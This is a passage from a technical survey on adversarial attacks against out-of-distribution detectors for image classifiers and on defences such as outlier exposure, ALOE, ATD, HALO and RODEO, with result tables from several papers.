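|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| MNIST digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

Before the attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of each kind of OOD image. At the larger attack budget, it missed 97.4% of the ImageNet images. The attack didn't target ODIN's score. It only raised the probability of a randomly chosen class, and ODIN's high temperature and extra pixel shift did not counteract this.

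The result for Gaussian noise depended on the network. Noise looks like an exception in the table, where the figures come from a DenseNet, but with a Wide ResNet, ODIN accepted close to 100% of the attacked noise images.

The classifier trained with generated outliers resisted the attack better, accepting fewer than half of the attacked images. Raising the budget hardly helped the attacker, and even an attack with an unlimited budget didn't reach 100% success. That is suspicious, because an attacker who can make any change could turn the image into a real CIFAR-10 picture, which the detector would normally accept. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the search too little information. If so, the low success rate reflects a weakness of PGD on this network, and a different search might do much better.

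### Outlier and inlier attacks compared

Stoica and colleagues report more recent figures and test the two attacks separately, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, six OOD test sets and 40 steps of PGD. The table gives AUROCs for the undefended scores. The last score, fDBD, estimates how far an image's features are from the nearest boundary between two classes.

| Score | Outlier attack, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Inlier attack, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
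|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 57.81 | 25.06 | 3.76 | 68.44 | 48.73 | 27.89 |
| Energy | 55.20 | 22.85 | 3.24 | 72.34 | 51.22 | 20.79 |
| GEN | 56.93 | 24.07 | 3.51 | 72.01 | 52.36 | 26.04 |
| ODIN | 52.57 | 25.85 | 5.62 | 69.08 | 50.43 | 24.81 |
| fDBD | 69.51 | 43.52 | 17.86 | 76.23 | 58.89 | 35.54 |

On unaltered images from the same benchmark, plain confidence has an AUROC of about 90%. An outlier attack with a budget of 2/255 lowers the AUROC close to chance, and a budget of 8/255 lowers it to 3.76%.

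An AUROC of 3.76% means that the attacked OOD image scores higher than the ID image in about 96 of 100 random pairs. The detector still separates the two groups almost perfectly, but ranks them in the wrong order.

Reversing the detector wouldn't help, because although it would catch the attacked images, it would also reject ordinary ID images and accept unaltered OOD ones. An operator could instead reject images with suspiciously high scores as well as low ones. This might catch the attacks in the table, because PGD kept raising the score after it had passed that of most ID images. But an attacker who knew about the second threshold could stop earlier, at a score typical of ID images. The detector can therefore already fail at an AUROC of around 50%, since the attacker only has to pass the check.

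On CIFAR-10, the outlier attack did more damage than the inlier attack for every score in the table. This is probably because the network assigns very high confidence to most ID images, so an inlier attack has to close a large gap between the top logit and the others, while an outlier attack often starts from logits that are close together. The pattern did not hold for every score on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, the AUROC of plain confidence was 5.73% under the outlier attack and 18.46% under the inlier attack, but the inlier attack did more damage to energy, with an AUROC of 2.11% compared with 5.23% under the outlier attack.

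These networks had ordinary training, so the figures don't show whether outlier exposure makes a network harder to attack.

### Outlier exposure under attack

Chen and colleagues tested outlier exposure, but they attacked the ID and OOD images at the same time. They used DenseNets and ran PGD for ten steps with a budget of only 1/255. FPR95 in the table is the share of OOD images accepted. All the figures are averages over six OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 networks.

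| Detector | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 51.67 | 99.98 | 91.61 | 10.34 |
| ODIN | 25.76 | 93.45 | 93.92 | 28.45 |
| Mahalanobis | 31.01 | 89.75 | 88.53 | 32.54 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.47 | 99.99 | 98.54 | 25.13 |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 4.17 | 99.02 | 98.55 | 34.29 |

Without an attack, outlier exposure cut the share of OOD images accepted from 52% to 4%. Under attack, both detectors accepted nearly all of them. The AUROC remained somewhat higher with outlier exposure (25% vs. 10% without), but both figures are well below chance.

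The threshold behind the FPR95 of 99.99% depends on the attack. The inlier attack lowers the scores of ID images, so the threshold has to drop to keep accepting 95% of them, and it drops so far that almost every attacked OOD image passes too. A deployed detector wouldn't necessarily accept 99.99% of attacked OOD images, because its operator would have set the threshold earlier, using unaltered ID images. The operator would see both attacked ID images rejected and attacked OOD images accepted.

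Attacking both in-distribution and OOD images does more damage than attacking OOD images alone, because the two sets of scores move towards each other. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) note in *HALO* that this effectively doubles the budget. If that were the only difference, Chen and colleagues' attack at 1/255 should do about as much damage as Stoica and colleagues' outlier attack at 2/255. But the AUROC for plain confidence was 10% under Chen and colleagues' attack and 58% under Stoica and colleagues', so the networks, the test images and the quantities the attacks optimised must also explain some of the gap. The 25% figure for outlier exposure is a poor estimate of how it would do if only the OOD images were altered.

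The results also depended on the ID data. On CIFAR-100, the same attack reduced the AUROC of outlier exposure from 87.73% to 2.94%. On GTSRB, which contains photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign, the AUROC fell only from 99.92% to 96.09%. Outlier exposure also gave real protection on GTSRB as the attack budget grew, at least as measured by AUROC.

| Budget, GTSRB | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, outlier exposure |
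|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.45 | 99.92 |
| 1/255 | 73.27 | 96.09 |
| 2/255 | 26.11 | 83.06 |
| 4/255 | 6.39 | 66.91 |

Traffic signs are standardised and look little like the scenes, textures and objects in the OOD test sets, which may have made the attack harder. But even at 2/255, a threshold that accepted 95% of the attacked signs also accepted 97% of the attacked OOD images. A detector with an AUROC of 83% can therefore be nearly useless at the usual threshold.

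### Do ordinary adversarial examples count as out-of-distribution?

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". Researchers disagree about whether an OOD detector should reject this image.

Chen and colleagues say a detector should not flag a slightly altered ID image. They consider only changes too small to affect what an image shows, so an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat and still belongs to the ID data. They also ran PGD against the classifier at 1/255 and tested the detectors on the results, using a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The undefended detectors in the table above flagged between 4% and 13% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, and at most about 5% of the attacked CIFAR-100 images. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their view, but it shows only that existing detectors accept such images, not that they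 should.

Lee and colleagues, who introduced the Mahalanobis score, take the opposite view: they treat OOD inputs and adversarial examples as two kinds of abnormal input and detect both with one method. It computes the Mahalanobis score at several layers and combines the scores using weights learned from examples. They tested it on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using four kinds of attack. When they learned the weights from examples of the same attack, the AUROC for separating adversarial examples from ordinary test images was between 91.6% and 99.9%. When they used only FGSM examples, the AUROC fell from 91.6% to 78.1% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, but stayed above 93% for the other two attacks.

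Whether the altered cat is OOD depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues label a test image ID if it shows a known class, so by their definition the altered cat is ID. Another definition calls a distribution OOD if it falls where the ID data have almost no probability. Adversarial examples are probably OOD under that definition, because a camera would hardly ever produce such pixel changes by accident.

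The choice affects how researchers grade detectors. By Chen and colleagues' standard, a robust detector must accept an ID image after any change within the budget, even one that makes the classifier mislabel it. A detector that rejected every misread stop sign would fail this test. For an operator, though, rejecting such a sign is better than acting on the wrong label, so it seems sensible to report the two abilities separately instead of making one part of the definition of the other.

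### Detectors against attacks on the classifier

Lorenz and colleagues tested the ability that Lee and colleagues had in mind, which is distinguishing altered ID images from the originals. They attacked only the classifier, then evaluated 16 post-hoc detectors. The PGD budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives some of the AUROCs, rounded to whole percentages. Relative Mahalanobis is a later variant of the Mahalanobis score.

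| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 44 | 87 | 4 | 61 |
| Energy | 40 | 85 | 0 | 64 |
| GEN | 42 | 86 | 0 | 63 |
| ODIN | 33 | 84 | 1 | 65 |
| Mahalanobis | 84 | 80 | 100 | 49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83 | 86 | 95 | 65 |

(Both networks are ResNets. Lorenz and colleagues also print results for a network with 200 ImageNet classes and for a Swin transformer, but the two sets of detection figures are identical to the last digit, which must be a copying error.)

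On CIFAR-10, plain confidence detected PGD examples very poorly and DeepFool examples fairly well. This fits how each attack works. PGD keeps pushing the image away from its true class until the budget runs out, so the image usually ends up deep inside a wrong class, where confidence is high. DeepFool stops just after the label changes, where the two classes are nearly tied and confidence is low. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also found that confidence fell below chance as a detector of PGD examples because the attack raised it. An attack aimed only at the classifier can therefore also defeat a confidence check.

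Of the 16 detectors, only the two Mahalanobis scores were useful against PGD, and Lorenz and colleagues say even these can only partly detect attacks. On ImageNet, the ordinary Mahalanobis score detected PGD almost perfectly but was close to chance against DeepFool and FGSM. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on unaltered ImageNet data, it was also far worse than plain confidence at detecting near-OOD images. Lorenz and colleagues see a general conflict between detecting adversarial images and detecting natural OOD images, with detectors rarely doing well at both.

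Newer detectors do only slightly better. *TriScore*, from October 2026, combines an energy score with two measures of how easily the network's prediction changes. Its tests used ten kinds of attack on four ImageNet networks. Averaged over the attacks, the AUROCs of 15 earlier detectors ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on the detector and the network, and TriScore's ranged from 62% to 72%. These averages probably hide large differences between attacks, as the contrast between PGD and DeepFool suggests.

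All of these attacks ignored the detector, so even a good result against them would be weak evidence of security. TriScore's designers concede that it is not robust to an attacker who targets it. One of the scores in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* measures how stable a network's decision is when the image changes slightly. When an attack with a budget of 4/255 also aimed for stability, this score's AUROC dropped to 9%. But only 6% of those attacks still fooled the classifier, so meeting both goals at once was difficult.

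### Why a hardened classifier is not enough

Adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case altered images, is the standard defense against ordinary adversarial examples. Sehwag and colleagues tested whether it also protects a classifier from attacks that start from out-of-distribution images. They used a CIFAR-10 network that was adversarially trained on in-distribution images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then altered different kinds of images within the same budget to try to make the network assign them randomly chosen classes.

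| Starting images | Attacks that reached the chosen class | Mean confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 22.9% | 0.81 |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 0.78 |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 0.80 |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 0.79 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 0.86 |

The attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 images against an ordinary network, so adversarial training clearly helped. But it helped much less for most foreign images than for the kind used in training. Adversarial training had made the network's output less sensitive to small changes in pictures of the known classes, but had not constrained it elsewhere. Ordinary outlier exposure leaves the same gap, except that it does control the output on the outliers used in training.

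The digits are an exception, and Sehwag and colleagues speculate that the digits' simple structure explains it. Attack success on the noise images fell from 87.9% to 7.1% when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability instead of a random class. An attacker trying to evade a detector can use any class, so the higher figure is more relevant.

### How realistic is the threat?

Most out-of-distribution inputs arise by accident, for example from a broken sensor or a rare disease, and for these the error rates on unaltered images are the relevant ones. The attack results apply where someone gains by getting an input accepted or rejected, as in biometric authentication, intrusion detection or content moderation.

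An attacker who has the network's weights can compute exact gradients. The weights are likely to be available if the operator has added a post-hoc detector to a public classifier, since the attacker can download the same classifier. Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder but does not rule it out because, as Lorenz and colleagues note, adversarial examples made for one network often work on others. Sehwag and colleagues had only query access to a commercial content moderation service, yet made it flag harmless images as objectionable. Attackers may also be able to act before the network is in use. Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) found in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* that tampering with training data can undermine outlier detection.

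Some scenarios in the literature are less convincing. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should slow down when it detects fog, and an attacker who alters its video feed so the fog looks normal. Someone with that much control over the feed could probably cause an accident more simply. Without access to the feed, the attacker would have to alter the scene in front of the camera, where changes of a few 255ths could easily disappear as the light and viewing angle vary. Tiny pixel changes are most plausible where users upload image files directly.

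The attacker can also make large changes to the image. In an ordinary adversarial example, the changes must be small to guarantee that the true label stays the same. If an attacker visibly repaints a cat as a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" hasn't made a mistake. An OOD image has no correct label among the known classes, so the detector should reject it however much the attacker changes it, as long as it doesn't come to show one of those classes.

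Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons for using a budget anyway. It preserves content the attacker wants to keep, such as a recognisable logo, and it lets researchers measure how close successful attacks are to an ordinary foreign image. Neither reason applies to an attacker who sends noise to a system that no human watches. In one of their physical tests, Sehwag and colleagues printed custom signs without limiting the size of the changes within a chosen area, and a traffic sign classifier read them as the intended real signs 95.2% of the time. Many attackers therefore don't need to keep to the experimental budget of 8/255, and could do at least as well with larger changes.

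## Does training on worst-case outliers restore detection?

Ordinary outlier exposure lowers confidence on the training outliers, but an attacker only needs to find a nearby point where the network is still confident. The obvious remedy is to run the attack during training. At each step, a search such as PGD starts from an auxiliary outlier and looks within the perturbation budget for the point where the network is most confident. Training then lowers the confidence there instead of on the original image. The search has to start again at each step because the weights have changed.

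In the earlier example, an outlier with ten equal logits already had the lowest possible loss, 2.30, but a change of 8/255 could raise its confidence to 93%. The altered image has a loss of 4.41, so training on it pushes the network to respond less to such changes.

Training on worst-case outliers recovers part of the detection performance lost under attack. Detectors trained this way can work well when the perturbations are tiny and the datasets are easy. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the best of them do clearly better than chance but much worse than on unaltered images.

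### Starting from noise

Hein and colleagues tried this with the smoothed noise images that they used as outliers. They called plain training on the noise CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) and the worst-case version ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training). ACET minimises

E_in[ L(f(x), y) ] + λ · E_z[ max_u log maxₖ fₖ(u) ]

where z is a noise image and u ranges over all images whose pixels differ from z by at most ε. If the search could turn an outlier into a real in-distribution image, the two parts of the loss would conflict. Noise is so unlike photographs that this almost never happens, so a large budget is safe. Hein and colleagues used ε = 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255, with 40 PGD steps in training and 200 in testing. The table gives AUROCs for their CIFAR-10 networks.

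| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Attacked noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Classroom scenes | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |

CEDA lowered the average confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, but the attack raised it to 98.5%. With ACET, the average confidence under the same attack was 11.2%. ACET also made the network less confident about noise images that had been scaled up and clipped to the valid range. The share of these images with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but was still 50.2% for SVHN. ACET did not reduce classification accuracy, with a test error of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 compared with 8.9% for ordinary training.

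ACET made almost no difference on unaltered photographs that resemble CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues did not attack foreign photographs, which are a more natural starting point for an attacker than noise. A later experiment suggests that training on worst-case noise gives little protection against such attacks. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to recognise one CIFAR-10 class and reject the other nine, attacking both the normal images and the outliers during training. When they attacked both groups of test images at 8/255, the AUROC was 15.2% for detectors trained with Gaussian noise as outliers and 69.3% for those trained with ImageNet photographs.

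### Photographs, and attacks on both sides

Chen and colleagues replaced the noise with photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images and also attacked the in-distribution images during training. Their method, ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), minimises

E_in[ max_δ −log f_y(x + δ) ] + λ · E_out[ max_δ L_OE(x′ + δ) ]

where f_y is the probability of the correct class, L_OE is the usual cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, and no pixel of δ may exceed ε. This is a min-max problem: the search picks the perturbations that make the loss as large as possible, and training picks the weights that make it small. Lowering the probability of the correct class resembles both an ordinary adversarial attack and an inlier attack, so the first term offers some protection against each.

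Chen and colleagues also trained two reduced versions to find out which parts mattered. ADV keeps only the first term, so it is standard adversarial training. AOE keeps both terms but leaves the outliers unaltered. It is unrelated to the 2026 method of the same name, which softens the uniform target. The table uses the test in which plain outlier exposure had collapsed, with both in-distribution and OOD images attacked at 1/255. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted.

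| Training | CIFAR-10 AUROC, no attack / attack | CIFAR-10 FPR95, attack | CIFAR-100 AUROC, no attack / attack | CIFAR-100 FPR95, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.54 / 25.13 | 99.99 | 87.73 / 2.94 | 100.00 |
| ADV | 87.23 / 66.73 | 98.44 | 71.77 / 41.34 | 99.64 |
| AOE | 97.76 / 78.39 | 88.91 | 84.57 / 53.80 | 95.79 |
| ALOE | 98.34 / 91.26 | 53.99 | 83.72 / 61.20 | 92.01 |

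On CIFAR-10, adding ordinary outliers to adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack by about 12 points, and attacking those outliers raised it by another 13. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a small network that classifies points in a plane to illustrate why training needs attacks on both in-distribution points and outliers. When they attacked only one of the two during training, the detector became robust to that attack but not to the other.

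Despite an AUROC of 91.26%, ALOE still accepted 54% of OOD images under attack, compared with 5% without one. On CIFAR-100 it accepted 92% under attack, which makes it nearly useless at this threshold. Using ODIN's score instead of plain confidence reduced these shares only to 42% and 88.5%. The attack could change each pixel value by at most one level out of 256, the smallest change possible.

ALOE did much better on German traffic signs, where plain outlier exposure already gave some protection. It accepted 0.7% of OOD images at 1/255 and 16% at 4/255, whereas outlier exposure accepted 26% and nearly 100%.

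On CIFAR-10, ALOE's AUROC fell to 83.3% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 73.5% at 3/255, then rose to 75.5% at 4/255. A larger budget shouldn't make the same network easier to defend, so Chen and colleagues probably retrained it for each budget. They ran each experiment only once, so the small rise at 4/255 may be due to chance.

### Choosing more informative outliers

A network soon learns to recognise most images in a large web collection as out-of-distribution, and further training on them achieves little. ATOM (2021), by the same five researchers, therefore mines the collection for informative outliers. The current network scores a large sample of outliers, and training concentrates on those it cannot easily distinguish from in-distribution images. The selection changes as the network improves.

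ATOM gives the classifier a reject class and uses that class's probability as the detection score. According to Lyons Keenan and colleagues, the method attacks a subset of the selected outliers during training but leaves the in-distribution images unaltered. Mining chooses which photographs to start from, and the attack covers small changes to each one.

### What happened at a larger budget

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues) argued that earlier evaluations were too easy because some allowed only tiny perturbations and others attacked the classifier instead of the detector.

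OSAD, a defence that trains the network to remove noise from its features and to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones, had been tested only against attacks on the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked its classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 41.9% but the detection AUROC was still 81.3%. When they attacked the detector instead, accuracy was 77.7% and the AUROC was 54.4%.

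They trained the earlier defences with a budget of 8/255 and attacked each detector directly at the same budget. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD test sets. ATOM and the paper's new method, ATD, use their own detection scores, and the others use plain confidence. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy, and it uses no outliers.

| Method | No attack | Inlier attack | Outlier attack | Both |
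|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| HAT | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| OSAD | 69.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 15.4 |
| AOE (plain outliers) | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The paper's main finding is that almost all earlier defences did worse than chance when the attacker altered both groups of images. When the attacker altered only the outliers, several did slightly better than chance. The best earlier result was 64.8%, for HAT with a different detection score, so a method never trained on outliers did better than ALOE.

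ATOM detected unaltered OOD images best but had almost no defence against inlier attacks, which it was not designed to resist. Its results against outlier attacks depended heavily on the dataset. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, its AUROC was 72.8%, almost the same as ATD's 73.9%.

The training outliers may have hurt ALOE's performance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues took them from Food-101, a set of food photographs much less varied than the web images in ALOE's original experiments. But ALOE also did poorly at 8/255 in a later test with more varied outliers, so the larger budget is probably the main reason for its decline.

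### How ATD recovered part of the loss

ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) doesn't use the classifier's confidence. It takes the features h(x) from a network already trained with HAT and trains a separate discriminator D to estimate the probability that they come from an in-distribution image. A generator G produces artificial features from random numbers z and tries to make the discriminator accept them. The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

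E_in[ log min_δ D(h(x + δ)) ] + α · E_out[ log(1 − max_δ D(h(x′ + δ))) ] + (1 − α) · E_z[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

with α = 0.5. The first term trains the discriminator to accept attacked in-distribution images, the second to reject attacked outliers and the third to reject generated features. The method doesn't attack the generated features, because the generator is already trying to fool the discriminator and an extra attack lowered the AUROC.

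Most of the protection seems to come from the HAT features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced them with features from an ordinary network, the AUROC with both groups attacked fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. It fell only to 51.1% when they kept the HAT features but trained the discriminator without attacks.

These features also gave ATD an advantage over the other methods. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that the HAT network had been trained on extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. Part of ATD's lead may therefore come from this extra data.

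### A comparison on more equal terms

Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose a further method, HALO, and compare it with earlier ones using the same network design, training outliers and test sets. HALO treats the unaltered outlier and the attack on it as two separate problems. Its loss on an outlier x′ is

KL(f(x′), U) + β · max_δ KL(f(x′), f(x′ + δ))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and U is the uniform distribution. The first term makes the output uniform on the original image. The second penalises the largest change that an attack can make to the output. ALOE combines these goals in a single loss on the attacked image, while HALO can adjust their balance through β. The idea comes from TRADES, an adversarial training method for classifiers.

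For an in-distribution image, HALO uses the classification loss plus the same penalty on changes. It also uses a "helper" term from HAT, which doubles the perturbation and trains the network to give the resulting image the label that an ordinary network gives to the image with the single perturbation. This discourages the network from extending each class further than the budget requires, which would reduce accuracy.

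The AUROCs in the table are averages over six OOD test sets for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks used 40 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. In these results, ATD's features did not benefit from extra data.

| Method | No attack | Inlier attack | Outlier attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
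| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| OSAD | 79.1 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

Plain outlier exposure gave no useful protection even when only the OOD images were attacked. Its AUROC fell from 96.6% to 1.0%, so its collapse in earlier tests was not just a result of attacking in-distribution and OOD images together.

TRADES, which uses no outliers, did about as well as ALOE against outlier attacks. Attacking outliers during training clearly helped at 1/255, but at 8/255 a better form of adversarial training on in-distribution images seems to help just as much.

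HALO had the highest average in every attacked setting. Its lead over ATD was larger on photographs than on average, because ATD's average was raised by an AUROC of 99.4% on attacked MNIST digits. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD had overfitted to this simple dataset. HALO did worst on CIFAR-100, the hardest test set, where its AUROC was 67.5% when only the outliers were attacked and 48.9% when the in-distribution images were attacked too.

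The gap narrowed when Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained both methods for longer and with extra, automatically labelled images. Average AUROCs under outlier attacks were then almost equal, at 80.1% for HALO and 79.8% for ATD, so the choice between them makes little difference to someone mainly worried about out-of-distribution inputs being accepted. HALO kept an advantage of about five points under inlier attacks.

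HALO's results don't seem to be due to weak test attacks. Raising the number of PGD steps from 5 to 120 lowered the AUROC under outlier attacks by only 0.6 points, and attacks that did not use HALO's gradients were less effective. The score used after training also mattered little, as the average AUROC under outlier attacks was 80.0% with GEN and 78.5% with plain confidence.

A detector with an AUROC of about 80% is still weak. When Chen and colleagues attacked ALOE at 2/255, ALOE had an AUROC of 83.3% but accepted 76% of OOD images at the usual threshold. That test also attacked the in-distribution images, which changes the threshold, so HALO's error rate could be different when only the outliers are attacked, but an attacker would probably still succeed often.

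Detection remains difficult with larger sets of classes. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, none of the methods had an average AUROC above 50% when Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had reported 55.3% for ATD under that kind of attack, but they used extra data and different test images.

### Generating outliers for the task

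A fixed collection of photographs may contain little that resembles the anomalies in a particular task. In a one-dimensional example, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any point by 0.5. If the training outliers are also centred on 4, the best boundary is at 2, and 6.7% of attacked anomalies get past it. If the training outliers are centred on 8 instead, the boundary moves to 4 and 69% get past. Mirzaei and colleagues prove a version of this result for data with many dimensions. They also show that training with outliers on only one side of the normal data can leave the detector unable to detect anomalies on the other side.

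Their method, RODEO, generates outliers near the normal data in four steps:

1. Find words close in meaning to the name of the normal class, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a normal image.
3. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by gradual denoising, while CLIP steers the result towards one of the new descriptions.
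4. Discard any image that CLIP still matches too closely to the normal class.

The amount of noise varies, so some outliers stay close to the original image and others change more. The detector then trains on attacked normal images and attacked outliers, with a separate class for the outliers.

The table compares adversarial training on generated outliers with the same training on a fixed set of outliers from ImageNet. In each CIFAR-10 or MNIST experiment, one class is normal and the others are anomalies. The attacks altered both normal and anomalous images and ran for 1,000 PGD steps. The table gives AUROCs without and with the attack.

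| Normal images | Budget | ImageNet outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.3 / 69.3 | 87.4 / 70.2 |
| MNIST | 8/255 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 99.4 / 94.6 |
| Head CT scans | 2/255 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 87.3 / 68.6 |
| Covid-19 chest images | 2/255 | 62.7 / 23.4 | 79.6 / 58.3 |
| Industrial products | 2/255 | 64.6 / 0.0 | 61.5 / 14.9 |

Generated outliers worked much better than ImageNet outliers on head scans, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. ImageNet contains many images that resemble CIFAR-10's classes, but few that resemble a CT scan. On the scans, the detector trained with ImageNet outliers performed poorly even before the attack, so RODEO improved ordinary detection as well as robustness to attack. Neither set of outliers worked well for industrial defects, which are often subtle.

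The same pattern appeared with classifiers that had many normal classes. With both groups attacked at 8/255, RODEO's AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 69.5% and ATD's was 69.1%. For CIFAR-100, RODEO's was 64.7% and ATD's was 54.8%.

In the same comparison, ALOE had an AUROC of only 5.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.7% and 35.9% in the two earlier tests at this budget. Its AUROC without an attack was 97.8%, close to the original result for ALOE at 1/255. Mirzaei and colleagues may therefore have used a network trained for the smaller budget. Results for "ALOE at 8/255" can come from a network trained at that budget or from one only attacked at it.

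### Results that need a stronger attack

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports much higher figures without using any outliers. Its method, SaGD, applies adversarial training to in-distribution images and looks for weights that keep the loss low even if they change slightly. It scores an image by its distance from nearby training images in feature space. On CIFAR-10, SaGD's AUROC averaged 94.8% over unaltered images and five attacks at 8/255, compared with 87.4% for ATD.

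These figures are not comparable with HALO's because the attacks came from a standard library for fooling classifiers, and the paper describes none aimed at SaGD's distance score. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC rose from 87.3% without an attack to 88.1% under PGD, which would be surprising if the attack had been designed to lower it. An undefended Mahalanobis detector also kept an AUROC of 73.6% under the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10. OSAD had also looked strong in this kind of test, but it did worse when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked its detector.

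Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, use a cheaper search. They generate artificial outliers and lower each one's energy with a single FGSM step, which makes it look more like in-distribution data to the detector. They then apply the usual outlier exposure loss. (They also abbreviate their method to AOE, making it the third with that name.)

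The main benefit was better detection of unaltered images, and much of the improvement came from varying the outliers rather than from finding the worst case. With the energy score on CIFAR-100, ordinary outlier exposure on the artificial outliers had an AUROC of 84.4%. Adding random noise to the outliers raised it to 91.1%, and using the FGSM step instead raised it to 93.7%. On CIFAR-10, random noise was almost as good as the FGSM step, at 96.6% compared with 96.8%.

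The robustness test also used only FGSM attacks on OOD images. The new detector stayed above chance at every budget tested, including some far larger than 8/255. But PGD, the stronger attack, might evade it much more often. Training with PGD instead of FGSM made detection worse, and it isn't clear why.

### Costs

Adversarial training often reduces classification accuracy. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, Chen and colleagues found that ALOE lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10, but from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. Most of this loss comes from attacking the in-distribution images. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training without outliers reached 70.6% accuracy, while plain outlier exposure reached 74.5%. When Botschen and colleagues attacked only the outliers, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by less than one point. They found that attacking the in-distribution images too made performance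 significantly worse.

The loss in ordinary detection is larger. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' comparison, the AUROC without an attack was 96.6% for plain outlier exposure, 91.1% for HALO and 76.5% for ALOE. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test set, HALO was seven points below outlier exposure. ATOM avoids this loss but has almost no defence against inlier attacks. An operator who expects broken cameras and unfamiliar objects rather than attackers would do better with plain outlier exposure.

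Worst-case training is also slow, because each search step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. The FGSM method roughly doubles the computation per outlier. HALO's ten-step search multiplies the computation per image by at least 11, for both in-distribution images and outliers. ACET runs its 40 steps only on the noise images, which make up half of each batch, but training still takes about 20 times as much computation as CEDA. RODEO also has to generate its outliers, which adds further computation.

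The protection may also be limited to the kind of change used in training. One SaGD experiment replaced the method's usual training attack with others. A network trained on FGSM examples had an AUROC of 91.2% under FGSM, but only 50.3% under Jitter, an attack that adds random noise to its objective, and 52.2% on unaltered images. All the attacks in that experiment limited the change to each pixel. Rotating an image, covering part of it or making a large visible change is outside the set of perturbations that these methods search.

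## Can low confidence be guaranteed?

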